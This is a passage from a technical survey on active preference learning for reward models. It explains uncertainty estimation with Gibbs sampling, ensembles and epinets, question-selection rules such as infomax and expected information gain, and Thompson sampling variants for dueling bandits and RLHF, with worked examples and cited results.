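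For a neural reward model, the main difficulty is the size of $H$, which grows with the square of the number of parameters. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) therefore computes $H$ only for the last layer, which has about 512 parameters and sits on a frozen language model. The matrix then has about 260,000 entries, and the method can be added to a reward model after ordinary training. But it treats everything below the last layer as known, so it misses any uncertainty about the features.

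Gibbs sampling avoids the normal approximation by drawing many sets of strengths from the posterior. Jayasinghe and colleagues use a version that gives each comparison $t$ an extra random quantity $\omega_t$, which follows a distribution called Polya-Gamma. Let $g_t=z_t^\top s$ be the gap in comparison $t$, and let $\kappa_t$ be 1/2 if the first option won and -1/2 if it lost. For a fixed $\omega_t$, the likelihood of the answer is proportional to

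$$\exp\!\left(\kappa_t g_t-\tfrac12\,\omega_t g_t^2\right).$$

This has the form of a normal distribution. The answer counts as if someone had measured the gap directly, with result $\kappa_t/\omega_t$ and error variance $1/\omega_t$. The sampler then alternates between two main steps:

1. Given the current strengths, draw a new $\omega_t$ for every comparison.
2. Given these values, draw new strengths from a normal distribution, whose precision matrix is $\sum_t\omega_t z_tz_t^\top$ plus the prior's precision.

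After many rounds, the strengths from the second step are draws from the true posterior. Jayasinghe and colleagues' model also estimates the spread of the strengths, so its estimates for options with few comparisons use information from the other options. This works well for a few dozen essays, but sampling all the weights of a large neural network in a similar way would take too much computation.

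### Ensembles and random priors

An ensemble represents the posterior with several networks, each a plausible fit to the answers. Osband and colleagues generalise this to an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input $z$, the epistemic index, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The variation in the output across values of $z$ shows the uncertainty due to a lack of data. In an ordinary ensemble, $z$ selects a member.

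Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten small networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. All ten take the same internal representation from a frozen copy of Gemini Nano as input, so the most computationally intensive part runs only once. In their tests of double Thompson sampling, the gains from adding networks levelled off at about ten.

If the ensemble members learn from the same answers, something has to keep them different. One option is the bootstrap, which trains each member on its own random resample of the answers. But if a new option has won all of its first three comparisons, no resample can contain a loss for it, and the members may agree far too soon that it is better. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) points out that the bootstrap has no source of uncertainty other than the observed data.

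Their remedy gives each member a second network whose random weights never change. The member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of its trainable and frozen networks. Training adjusts the trainable network until the sum fits the available answers. Where there are no answers, nothing forces the trainable networks to cancel the differences between the frozen ones, so the members' predictions still differ. Dwaracherla and colleagues get a similar effect by penalising each network for moving away from its random starting weights, and they weaken the penalty as answers accumulate.

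Disagreement about unfamiliar replies therefore depends partly on the scale of the random functions, which the designer chooses. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept whichever worked best for each selection rule. Such trials are easy to run with a simulated rater, but each one uses up labels when the raters are people.

Osband and colleagues also designed a cheaper alternative to the ensemble, the epinet. It is a small network that reads the features $\phi(x)$ of a large one and adds a correction to its output:

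$$f(x,z)=\mu(x)+\sigma^{L}(\phi(x),z)+\sigma^{P}(\phi(x),z).$$

Here $\mu$ is the ordinary prediction, $\sigma^L$ is trainable and $\sigma^P$ is a frozen random prior. The index $z$ is a vector of random normal numbers, so one run of the large network can supply as many draws as needed. On the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, an epinet gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, and the whole system had fewer parameters than two of those networks.

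### Why joint predictions are the better test

Researchers often judge a reward model by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each answer, averaged over answers scored one at a time. This measures almost nothing about epistemic uncertainty. In the example above, the ensemble's loss on any single answer about either pair is exactly one bit, the same as for a model that always gives each answer a probability of one half.

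A joint prediction assigns one probability to several answers together. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the first reply in the untested pair, and nine of the next ten choose it. A model that independently predicts 0.5 each time gives this sequence a probability of one in 1,024, a loss of 10 bits. The ensemble loses only 5.7 bits, because half its members predicted such a run. The test also penalises false uncertainty. If raters were evenly split on this pair and five of the ten chose each reply, the same ensemble would lose 17.4 bits, while the independent model would still lose 10.

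Osband and colleagues prove that a model can have a small loss on single answers and still support decisions no better than random guessing, but that a small enough loss on joint predictions guarantees nearly optimal decisions. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for several classes of decision problem, including ones where a system learns by trying options. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) scored uncertainty methods on simple synthetic problems and found clear differences between them only on joint predictions of ten outcomes.

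The test needs related queries, because two queries chosen at random from a large collection usually have little to do with each other, so their joint prediction is close to the product of the single ones. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore drew two queries at a time and built each test batch by repeating those two in random order. After training on 40,000 queries, the ensemble and a single reward model had similar losses on single answers, but the ensemble's joint loss was much lower. This shows that the disagreement among the ensemble's models was informative about the simulated rater, but not that each probability was correct.

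Frozen priors seem important for estimating uncertainty. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) reports that training reduces an epistemic network's uncertainty only near the training data, and that frozen prior functions greatly improve joint predictions.

### From uncertainty to a question

In the version of Dwaracherla and colleagues, infomax works as follows:

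1. Generate 100 candidate replies to the prompt.
2. Draw 30 epistemic indices, and for each one compute a reward for every reply.
3. For every pair of replies and every draw $m$, turn the two rewards into a win probability $p_m$.
4. Calculate the variance of $p_m$ across the draws, and show the rater the pair with the largest variance.

Several other rules differ only in the fourth step. Write $\bar p$ for the average of the $p_m$ and $h(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the entropy of an answer, which is one bit when either option is equally likely to win and zero when the outcome is certain. Predictive entropy picks the pair with the largest $h(\bar p)$, the one whose average prediction is closest to even. Expected information gain picks the pair with the largest

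$$h(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}h(p_m).$$

The term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if the strengths were known, so subtracting it removes the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among raters. Houlsby and colleagues derived this form from the older goal of minimizing the posterior's entropy. Pursuing that goal directly requires computing a new posterior for every possible answer to every possible question. But an answer reveals exactly as much about the strengths as the strengths reveal about the answer, so the calculation needs only the current posterior and a few entropies of yes-or-no outcomes.

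A cruder measure, sometimes called query by committee, counts votes. If a fraction $v$ of the members favour the first option, the score is $v(1-v)$. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses this measure alongside expected information gain. For the two example pairs, the scores are:

| Measure | Split pair | Untested pair |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted win rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
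| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Vote score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Infomax variance | 0.0005 | 0.21 |
| Expected information gain | 0.001 bits | 0.53 bits |

Predictive entropy cannot separate the pairs because it uses only the ensemble's average prediction. Counting votes fails too, since a member that predicts 0.52 counts as much as one that predicts 0.9.

Infomax and expected information gain sometimes select different pairs. Suppose two members predict 0.6 and 0.4 for one pair, and 0.99 and 0.85 for another. The variance is about twice as large for the even pair, so infomax picks it. But the information gain is 0.03 bits for the even pair and 0.06 bits for the lopsided one. The favorite in the lopsided pair would rarely lose, but a loss would be strong evidence against the member that predicted 0.99.

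When the posterior is narrow and nearly normal, expected information gain selects the same comparison as the D-optimal rule applied one question at a time. For the earlier chain of 400 comparisons, both of these rules and infomax select A and C. Predictive entropy selects A and B because they are the most evenly matched pair, although raters have already compared them 100 times.

Houlsby and colleagues compared these rules on three artificial and eight real classification datasets, and on three preference tasks built from numerical data. Expected information gain was best or close to best throughout, and on average every alternative needed more answers to reach the same classification accuracy. Predictive entropy and vote counting did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points at the boundary between the classes, where answers stayed unpredictable no matter how many the system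 collected. On many of the real datasets, predictive entropy did as well as expected information gain, which suggests that those answers contained little noise.

The knowledge gradient starts from what the analyst wants to improve. It chooses a utility $U$ that scores a posterior, imagines each possible answer, and picks the pair with the largest expected improvement:

$$\bar p\,U(\text{posterior if } i \text{ wins})+(1-\bar p)\,U(\text{posterior if } j \text{ wins})-U(\text{posterior now}).$$

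The original knowledge gradient uses the estimated value of the best option as its utility. Jayasinghe and colleagues need a full ranking, so they propose three other utilities. KG-Tau selects the comparison whose answer is expected to change the current order most. KG-Entropy selects the one expected to most reduce uncertainty about each option's rank. KG-SSR selects the one expected to most increase a reliability score, which is one minus the ratio of the average posterior variance to the variance of the estimated strengths.

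Considering every possible answer takes a lot of computation because each one would need its own run of the Gibbs sampler. With 10 options there are 45 pairs and 90 possible answers, and with 20 options there are 380 possible answers. Jayasinghe and colleagues replace these runs with a formula that directly updates the means and covariances of a normal approximation. Because the rule accounts only for the next answer, it can undervalue a comparison that would be useful only in combination with later ones.

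### Ensemble disagreement in early reward models

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought choosing questions by ensemble disagreement into modern reward modelling in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games, using comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They used an ensemble of three reward models, each fitted to a bootstrap resample of the answers. The system sampled ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each model predict the winner of every pair, and sent raters the pairs whose predictions had the highest variance.

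Christiano and colleagues tested their selection rule by repeating the experiments with randomly chosen pairs. These runs used artificial answers computed from each task's true reward, 700 per robot task and 5,500 per game. The researchers call the rule a crude approximation and report that it impaired performance in some tasks. They do not explain why, but three bootstrapped models without random priors give a poor estimate of the system's uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues suggest instead choosing pairs by the expected value of the information each would provide.

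The timing of the questions also mattered. When the system gathered all its answers at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the game Pong, some agents then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

Later results from simulated control tasks are mixed but mostly favourable. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing by disagreement improved performance in some robot tasks and made no difference in others. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that choosing by disagreement beat random selection in every setting tried on one running task. The advantage was largest when the system started with 50 random questions. With 25, the initial ensemble was probably too poor for its disagreement to be useful, and with 100, the reward model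 was probably good enough without selection.

*LEMUR* (2026) compared random selection with an entropy rule that chose from ten times as many candidates, and found only a modest gain. For a fixed budget, showing a longer stretch of behaviour in each question mattered more than which stretches the system chose. Random selection needs no ensemble or candidate pool, so a small gain may not justify the extra computation. With language models, active selection has sometimes reduced the number of labels needed by much more, as a later section describes.

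### Ranking experiments at different noise levels

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested six ways to choose pairs: random selection, random selection without repeats, an entropy rule that picks the pair whose winner is hardest to predict, and the three versions of the knowledge gradient. They simulated all the answers, using 5 to 25 options and a budget of 5 to 30 comparisons per option. The options' true abilities had a standard deviation of about 15. In each comparison, each option's performance was its true ability plus random noise, and the better performance won. The standard deviation $\sigma$ of this noise ranged from almost 0 to 10. They ran every combination 50 times.

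The entropy rule recovered the order best at every noise level up to $\sigma=5$, where KG-SSR was a close second and KG-Tau was third. At $\sigma=10$, KG-SSR recovered the order slightly better than the entropy rule. With 10 options and 100 comparisons, the median ranking had about three of the 45 pairs in the wrong order under KG-SSR and four under the entropy rule. Even at $\sigma=10$, though, the posterior under the entropy rule more accurately reproduced the full range of ranks each option might take.

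The change in which method wins fits the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty. When the better option nearly always wins, an even prediction means the model lacks data. As noise grows, more of the even predictions reflect outcomes that are close to chance, and the entropy rule uses comparisons on them. This could matter for chatbot replies, where ratings may be noisier than in these experiments. Even at $\sigma=10$, two comparisons of a random pair here would agree about three quarters of the time, compared with 62% for the simulated rater of Dwaracherla and colleagues.

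KG-Entropy did worst at $\sigma=5$, although it targets the same kind of uncertainty as the successful entropy rule. In a further test by Jayasinghe and colleagues with 15 options and 450 comparisons, KG-Entropy showed 99% of the possible pairs at least once, while the entropy rule showed only 49%. These counts cast doubt on their suggestion that KG-Entropy explores too little because it looks one step ahead. More plausibly, it spread its comparisons too thinly over pairs that were easy to order. The entropy rule ranked well despite skipping half the pairs, but the paper's convergence theorem doesn't cover it because of those skipped pairs.

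Another experiment replaced some of the answers with coin tosses. With 10 options, 100 comparisons, $\sigma=5$ and the entropy rule, replacing 30% of the answers left the median ranking almost unchanged, with about two of the 45 pairs in the wrong order. The tolerance depended on the noise already present. The table shows the largest share of random answers, in steps of ten percentage points, that still kept the proportion of wrongly ordered pairs to a given target:

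| Noise $\sigma$ | Rule | At most 10% of pairs wrong | At most 5% of pairs wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Entropy | 50% | 40% |
| 1.25 | KG-SSR | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | Entropy | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | KG-SSR | 20% | 10% |
| 10 | Entropy | 20% | Never reached |
| 10 | KG-SSR | 0% | Never reached |

Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest saving money by mixing coin tosses with human judgements. But a coin toss carries no information about the options, so an analyst who knows which answers are random would do better to leave them out. The result is more useful as evidence that a ranking can stay accurate despite careless raters.

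It also concerns only the order, and random answers distort the gaps as well by pulling every win rate towards 0.5. If 30% of answers are random, a true win rate of 0.9 becomes 0.78, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit shrinks the estimated gap in strength from 2.2 to 1.3. A school that turned these strengths into marks would understate the differences between pupils even if it ranked them all correctly. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this kind of error in their reward model by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time.

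### Questions about options nobody will use

Infomax and expected information gain measure how much a rater's answer would reveal, regardless of how it will be used. Suppose two ensemble members score four replies to a prompt. They give two garbled replies rewards of -2 and -6 but disagree about which is better. They give two good replies rewards of 2.0 and 1.5 and again disagree about the order. Comparing the garbled replies has an expected information gain of 0.87 bits, against 0.04 for the good ones, so the rater sees the garbled pair. Yet both members already score both garbled replies far below both good ones, so best-of-N sampling would never return a garbled reply.

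Expected information gain doesn't take into account how the model will be used, which Houlsby and colleagues regard as an advantage when nobody knows this in advance. In their experiments, it also did at least as well as two methods that were given the test questions beforehand. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that reducing uncertainty about a model's parameters may do little to improve the predictions that matter, and that choosing well requires specifying the inputs for those predictions.

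A rule can limit the waste by fixing one reply before choosing the other. Cercola and colleagues first pick the reply that looks best under a random draw from the posterior, then choose the second partly for the variance of the predicted outcome and partly for its strength. On a two-dimensional mathematical test function, weighting the two criteria equally found the optimum with fewer comparisons than using either alone.

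In the language-model experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suggest that this kind of waste may be the reason.

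## Thompson sampling for pairs and for larger option sets

Thompson sampling directs comparisons towards options that could still be the best. It acts on one random draw from the posterior at a time, so raters see an option only if it ranks first in some plausible draw.

### Single options

The method is easiest to follow when raters judge one option at a time, with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) sets out the standard form. Each option $k$ has an unknown chance of a thumbs-up, and a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ describes what the answers so far imply about that chance. Each round has three steps:

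1. Draw a value from every option's Beta distribution.
2. Show the option with the highest draw.
3. Add 1 to that option's $\alpha_k$ after a thumbs-up, or to its $\beta_k$ after a thumbs-down. The other distributions stay as they were.

Suppose all the parameters start at 1, option X has seven thumbs-up out of ten, and option Y has one out of two. The distributions are then Beta(8, 4), with mean 0.67, and Beta(2, 2), with mean 0.5. A greedy rule, which always shows the option with the highest mean, would show X. Thompson sampling would show Y 27% of the time, which is the posterior probability that Y is better. In general, it shows each option with the probability that the option is best, given the answers so far.

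Researchers usually judge such rules by their regret, which is the total amount by which the options shown fall short of the best one. If the true rates of X and Y are 0.7 and 0.5, showing Y adds 0.2 to the regret each time. This measure suits a website, where each showing affects a real visitor. Scheid and colleagues instead use simple regret, which depends only on the quality of the final choice.

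A rule with low regret can be slow to confirm which option is best. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, notes that Thompson sampling eventually spends almost all its measurements on the apparent winner, so it needs a huge number of them to rule out the alternatives. His top-two version picks two plausible winners and tosses a coin to decide which to measure. With a fair coin, half the measurements go to the best option in the long run, and the posterior probability of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially, at no less than half the fastest possible rate. Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues (2022), in *Top Two Algorithms Revisited*, call the two candidates the leader and the challenger, and show that the leader can simply be the option with the best results so far.

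### Double Thompson sampling

Each comparison shows two options, and its regret is zero only if both are the best option. A rule that minimises regret must therefore end up comparing the best option with itself. Such a comparison yields no information, so a rule that compared a mediocre option with itself too early could get stuck repeating that comparison.

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) solves this with two separate draws. The method keeps a posterior for the win rate of every pair and does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, so it allows for raters preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It looks for the Copeland winner, the option that beats the most others, where one option beats another if it wins more than half the time. An option that beats all the others is a Condorcet winner.

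Let $B_{ij}$ be the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$. Round $t$ has four steps:

1. Prune. For each pair, calculate an upper confidence bound on the win rate,
$$u_{ij}=\frac{B_{ij}}{B_{ij}+B_{ji}}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{B_{ij}+B_{ji}}},$$
where $\alpha$ sets the width. Count how many opponents each option might still beat, meaning those with $u_{ij}>1/2$, and keep only the options with the highest count.
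2. Choose the first option. Draw a win rate for every pair from Beta($B_{ij}+1$, $B_{ji}+1$), and pick the remaining option that beats the most others under this draw.
3. Choose the second option. Draw new win rates against the first option and pick the option with the highest. Leave out any option that has already beaten the first one convincingly, meaning that its lower confidence bound is above 1/2. The first option also takes part, with a win rate of exactly 1/2.
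4. Ask the rater and update the count for that pair.

If no rival draws a win rate above 1/2 in the third step, the rule compares the first option with itself.

Wu and Liu use an extreme case to show why pruning matters. Option 1 beats every other option, but only 50.1% of the time, while option 2 always beats every option except option 1. Under most draws, option 2 beats more opponents than option 1 does, so the rule keeps choosing it first. After enough comparisons between the two, the upper bound on option 2's probability of beating option 1 falls below 1/2, and pruning removes option 2. With the value of $\alpha$ that Wu and Liu used in their experiments, this would take about eight million comparisons. In those experiments, pruning seldom removed anything under most practical settings.

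Wu and Liu measure regret by the share of opponents each option beats. In the running example, A beats all four others, B beats three and E beats none, so comparing A with B adds 0.125 to the regret, comparing A with E adds 0.5, and comparing A with itself adds nothing. For $K$ options and $T$ comparisons, they prove that the regret is at most of order $K^2\log T$, provided no pair is exactly even. With a Condorcet winner and a further condition that excludes ties, the bound improves to order $K\log T+K^2\log\log T$.

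The proof works by limiting how often the rule makes each inferior comparison. When A is the first option, the number of times that $j$ is the second is at most about

$$\frac{\log T}{D(p_{jA}\,\|\,1/2)},\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

plus a term that does not grow with $T$. The divergence $D$ measures how easily the answers reveal that the pair is not evenly matched. For the running example, the formula gives:

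| Second option | Chance of beating A | Limit for 10,000 rounds | Limit for 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.43 | 830 | 1,240 |
| C | 0.27 | 83 | 125 |
| D | 0.12 | 28 | 42 |
| E | 0.03 | 16 | 25 |

Increasing the budget a hundredfold raises these limits by only half. The full bound also covers rounds in which a weaker option comes first, but no part of it grows faster than $\log T$.

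When several options tie as Copeland winners, the rule keeps exploring all of them, and its regret grows with the number of tied winners, according to the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018). Wu and Liu's refinement breaks ties in favour of the option with the lowest estimated regret.

### The simpler version for language models

Wu and Liu's rule needs repeated comparisons of the same pair, but a language model's replies are usually new. The rule would also need 4,950 separate posteriors for 100 candidates, one for each pair. A simpler version uses a single posterior over the options' strengths, so an answer about one pair also informs the others. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes this version as drawing two options independently, each with the probability that it is the best.

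Dwaracherla and colleagues implement it in three steps for each prompt:

1. Draw one reward function from the posterior, which in their ensemble means picking one of the ten networks, and take the reply it scores highest.
2. Draw again, and take the highest-scoring reply under the new draw.
3. If the two replies are the same, repeat the second step until they differ. After a fixed number of failures, pick the second reply at random.

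This version has no pruning, and it never compares a reply with itself because the outcome is already known and the goal is to collect useful answers. It resembles Russo's top-two rule in that it shows two plausible winners, but it doesn't flip a coin to choose between them.

If all ten networks score the same reply highest, every further draw returns that reply, so the second reply always comes from the random fallback. If one of the ten scores a different reply highest, five further draws find that reply 41% of the time, and thirty find it 96% of the time. The number of draws allowed therefore affects how often raters see replies that no network scores highest.

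*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean and standard deviation of an ensemble's scores for each reply, then draws a reward uniformly from within $\beta$ standard deviations of the mean. Drawing each reply's reward separately loses information about how the scores move together. If two replies are nearly identical, each network gives them nearly the same score, even when the scores for both vary widely between networks. Separate draws then make the difference between the two rewards look uncertain when it is not.

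### How uncertainty determines exposure

A small calculation shows how the posterior controls exposure, the number of times raters see an option. Suppose a leader's strength has posterior mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and a challenger's has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. If both posteriors are normal and independent, the challenger draws higher with probability

$$P=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{1-0}{\sqrt{0.2^2+\sigma^2}}\right),$$

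where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\sigma=0.5$, the square root is 0.54, so the challenger has to overcome a gap of 1.86 standard deviations, which happens in about 3% of draws. For $\sigma=1.5$, the square root is 1.51, the gap is only 0.66 standard deviations, and the challenger wins about 25% of draws.

Suppose the challenger really has strength 0 and starts with a standard deviation of 1.5. Each comparison with the leader adds about 0.197 units of information, because the true gap is 1. If the posterior mean stays at 0 and the leader's strength is treated as known when updating, the challenger's exposure falls as follows:

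| Comparisons with the leader so far | Challenger's standard deviation | Share of draws it wins | Average wait for a winning draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 25% | 4 draws |
| 3 | 1.0 | 16% | 6 draws |
| 18 | 0.5 | 3% | 32 draws |
| 54 | 0.3 | 0.3% | 360 draws |

Thompson sampling shows the leader more and more often because each answer about the challenger makes the challenger's sampled value less likely to exceed the leader's. The next answer about the challenger therefore takes longer to arrive.

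The same calculation shows how a neglected option can return. A good reply may lose its first few comparisons through bad luck and end up with an estimated strength of 0. A greedy rule would not show it again unless the results of other comparisons changed the estimates. But after so few comparisons its posterior should still be wide, and with a standard deviation of 1.5 it beats the leader in one draw out of four. If the posterior is well calibrated, this rate is right, because a quarter of options in this position are better than the leader.

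If an overconfident model assigns the unlucky reply a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 1.5, the reply wins about one-ninetieth as many draws. Melikidze and colleagues' uniform draws can exclude it completely if the designer sets $\beta$ too low. With $\beta=1$ and the challenger's standard deviation at 0.5, the leader's range is 0.8 to 1.2 and the challenger's is -0.5 to 0.5, so the challenger cannot win. With $\beta=2$, the ranges overlap and the challenger wins 5% of draws.

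The resampling step gives challengers more exposure than these percentages suggest. Suppose two leaders each have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2, and one challenger has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The challenger is the best option in 1.7% of draws. But when a leader is drawn first, the second place must go to the other leader or the challenger, so the challenger appears in 5% of pairs. If the challenger's standard deviation is 1.5 instead, it appears in 52% of pairs, fairly close to the 67% expected under random selection.

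### Pairing the best with the worst

Melikidze and colleagues also propose double reversed Thompson sampling, which pairs the best reply under one draw with the worst reply under another, resampling if they are the same. A related rule, DeltaUCB, uses no random draws. It picks the pair in which one reply would be most likely to beat the other if the first were as good and the second as bad as their confidence bounds allow.

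The reason for seeking large gaps is the "delta learning hypothesis", which says that when language models are trained directly on pairs of chosen and rejected replies, the difference in quality between the two matters more than how good either one is. Melikidze and colleagues used an AI judge to label their pairs, and found that ordinary double Thompson sampling often paired two strong replies. The reversed variant kept strong chosen replies but paired them with much weaker ones. They argue that such pairs give a less noisy training signal.

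For estimating strengths, these are often poor questions. In the running example, the reversed variant would tend to pair A with E, the least informative pair of all. The variant does, however, change which options raters see. For the two leaders and one challenger above, the challenger's share of pairs would be:

| Selection rule | Challenger's standard deviation 0.5 | Challenger's standard deviation 1.5 |
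|---|---|---|
| Random | 67% | 67% |
| Double Thompson sampling | 5% | 52% |
| Reversed variant | 98% | 88% |

The reversed variant shows the challenger less often when its strength is more uncertain, because the uncertainty lowers the estimated probability that the challenger is the worst option. In a larger pool, raters would see many of the best and worst options but would rarely see one that is reliably in the middle, such as C, because it would rarely be picked as either.

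### Larger option sets

Agrawal, Avadhanula and colleagues (2017), in *Thompson Sampling for the MNL-Bandit*, extend the method to sets chosen from $N$ items, such as advertisements on a web page. Each user sees up to $K$ items and picks one or none, following the multinomial logit model. "None" has strength zero, which fixes the zero point that ordinary comparisons leave open. Item $i$ has weight $v_i=e^{s_i}$ and earns revenue $r_i$ when a user picks it, so the expected revenue from a set $S$ is

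$$R(S,v)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}r_iv_i}{1+\sum_{j\in S}v_j}.$$

The difficulty is that the chance of picking an item depends on everything else in the set, so one answer links the estimates of all the items shown. Agrawal and colleagues avoid this by offering the same set repeatedly:

1. Draw. For each item, draw $\theta_i$ from Beta($n_i$, $V_i$) and convert it to a weight $\mu_i=1/\theta_i-1$. Both parameters start at 1.
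2. Choose the set. Find the set of at most $K$ items with the highest expected revenue under the drawn weights.
3. Offer this set to one user after another until someone picks none.
4. Update. For every item in the set, add 1 to $n_i$ and add the number of users who picked the item to $V_i$.

The third step works because the odds of a user picking item $i$ over "none" are $v_i$ to 1, whatever else is in the set. The number of times users pick $i$ before someone picks "none" therefore follows a geometric distribution with mean $v_i$, which makes the Beta update exact. So the method relies on independence from irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that failed in the red and blue bus example.

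Suppose users have picked an item twice over four such runs. The distribution for $\theta_i$ is then Beta(5, 3), and the item's weight has a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.66. After forty runs and twenty picks, the mean is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.14. As with pairs, the system sometimes draws a high weight for an item it has seldom offered and returns that item to the set.

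If all items earn the same revenue, the best set consists of the $K$ items with the highest drawn weights. With unequal revenues, the best set can exclude a popular item. An item with weight 0.5 and revenue 1 earns 0.33 per user on its own. Adding an item with weight 1 and revenue 0.2 lowers the total to 0.28, because some users pick it instead of the higher-revenue item. The system would then stop collecting answers about the low-revenue item, although users like it more.

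The guarantee applies to a modified version of the algorithm. The proof needs frequent rounds in which every item in the best set draws a weight at least as high as its true weight. If ten items each do so half the time, independently, this happens about once in 1,000 rounds. Agrawal and colleagues therefore replace the Beta distributions with normal ones and use a single random number $z$ for all the items:

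$$\mu_i=\hat v_i+z\,\hat\sigma_i,$$

where $\hat v_i$ is the estimated weight and $\hat\sigma_i$ the spread. All the draws are then high together or low together. Because this reduces exploration, the algorithm repeats the draw $K$ times and gives each item its highest value.

If revenues are between 0 and 1 and "none" is at least as popular as any single item, the regret after $T$ users is at most of order $\sqrt{NT}\log(TK)$, plus a smaller term of order $N\log^2(TK)$. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{NT}$ in the worst case. But the proof uses a much larger spread than a calibrated posterior would have. With ten items per set and 200,000 users, an item with 100 runs and an estimated weight of 0.5 would have a spread of about 3.5, roughly forty times its posterior standard deviation.

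In simulations with 1,000 items, sets of ten and 200,000 users, every version of Thompson sampling had lower regret than an earlier algorithm based on upper confidence bounds. The version with a single shared random number had the lowest regret, and repeating the draw $K$ times increased it somewhat.

The assumption about "none" is reasonable for advertisements, which most people ignore, but raters usually have to pick one of the replies they see. Without a "none" answer, the third step would never end. A system can instead draw strengths for all the options from their joint posterior and show the options with the highest draws. Bandit MaxDiff, covered in a later section, applies Thompson sampling to sets of survey items.

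### Guarantees for general reward models

Wu and Liu's bound grows with the number of options, so it is of little use for a language model, which has an unlimited number of possible replies. In *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, Feng and Fu (2025) prove a bound that depends instead on how complex the model of values is. In each round, their algorithm draws a value function from the posterior and finds the best policy (way of acting) under it. A rater then compares the result of this policy with that of the previous round's policy.

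Regret here adds up how far both policies fall short of the best one. After $T$ rounds it is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{d\,T\,\beta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in each task, $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of functions needed to cover the class, and $d$ is the "Bellman eluder dimension". Roughly, $d$ measures how many times new situations can expose errors that earlier data did not reveal. If $d$ is small and $\beta$ grows only logarithmically, the average regret per comparison shrinks at about $1/\sqrt T$.

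The proof relies on the fact that, in Thompson sampling, the drawn function and the true function have the same distribution given the answers so far. The value that the drawn function predicts for its own best policy therefore equals, on average, the value of the truly best policy. So the new policy's average regret equals the average amount by which the drawn function overestimates that policy's value. Each round collects data about that policy, so these overestimates cannot stay large for long.

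The guarantee has demanding conditions. The function class must contain the true values and remain closed under the operation that computes values one step at a time, even after Feng and Fu enlarge it to include everything the posterior might produce. They leave open whether classes that are easy to learn stay that way once enlarged. For a general finite class, their argument may give only linear regret, which is not a useful guarantee. They also say that computing the posterior is the algorithm's bottleneck and that approximate sampling, which would include the ensembles used in practice, has no such guarantee.

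Results for simpler reward models are stronger. When the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, prove regret of order $d\sqrt T$, which is nearly the best possible. To explore more, their algorithm adds a "feel-good" term to the posterior that gives extra weight to optimistic models, meaning those that predict a high maximum reward. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that standard Thompson sampling can be too slow to try such models.

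Choosing two promising replies does not always produce a useful comparison. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study a rule that favours replies whose advantage over a reference reply is uncertain and draws both replies in a pair from the same policy. In their example, the reference reply is the best of three, but the rule keeps comparing the other two with each other, which leaves their gaps to the reference unknown. With probability at least 16%, the policy falls short by at least half a unit of reward in every round after the first for an exponentially long time. This lasts for about 11,000 rounds if the reward range is ten times the weight of the Kullback-Leibler penalty.

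Li and Yan's remedy is to compare a reply from the new policy with one from the previous policy, as Feng and Fu do. Their example is not direct evidence against double Thompson sampling, because a reply whose relative strength is very uncertain would be the best in some draws.

Random draws may not be necessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves regret of order $\log T$ for a rule that simply uses the current best estimate. The objective includes the Kullback-Leibler penalty, which keeps the language model's replies varied and so provides some exploration without a special rule. However, the order of growth omits constant factors, which Li and Yan's example shows can be enormous for some rules.

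### Low regret and poor options

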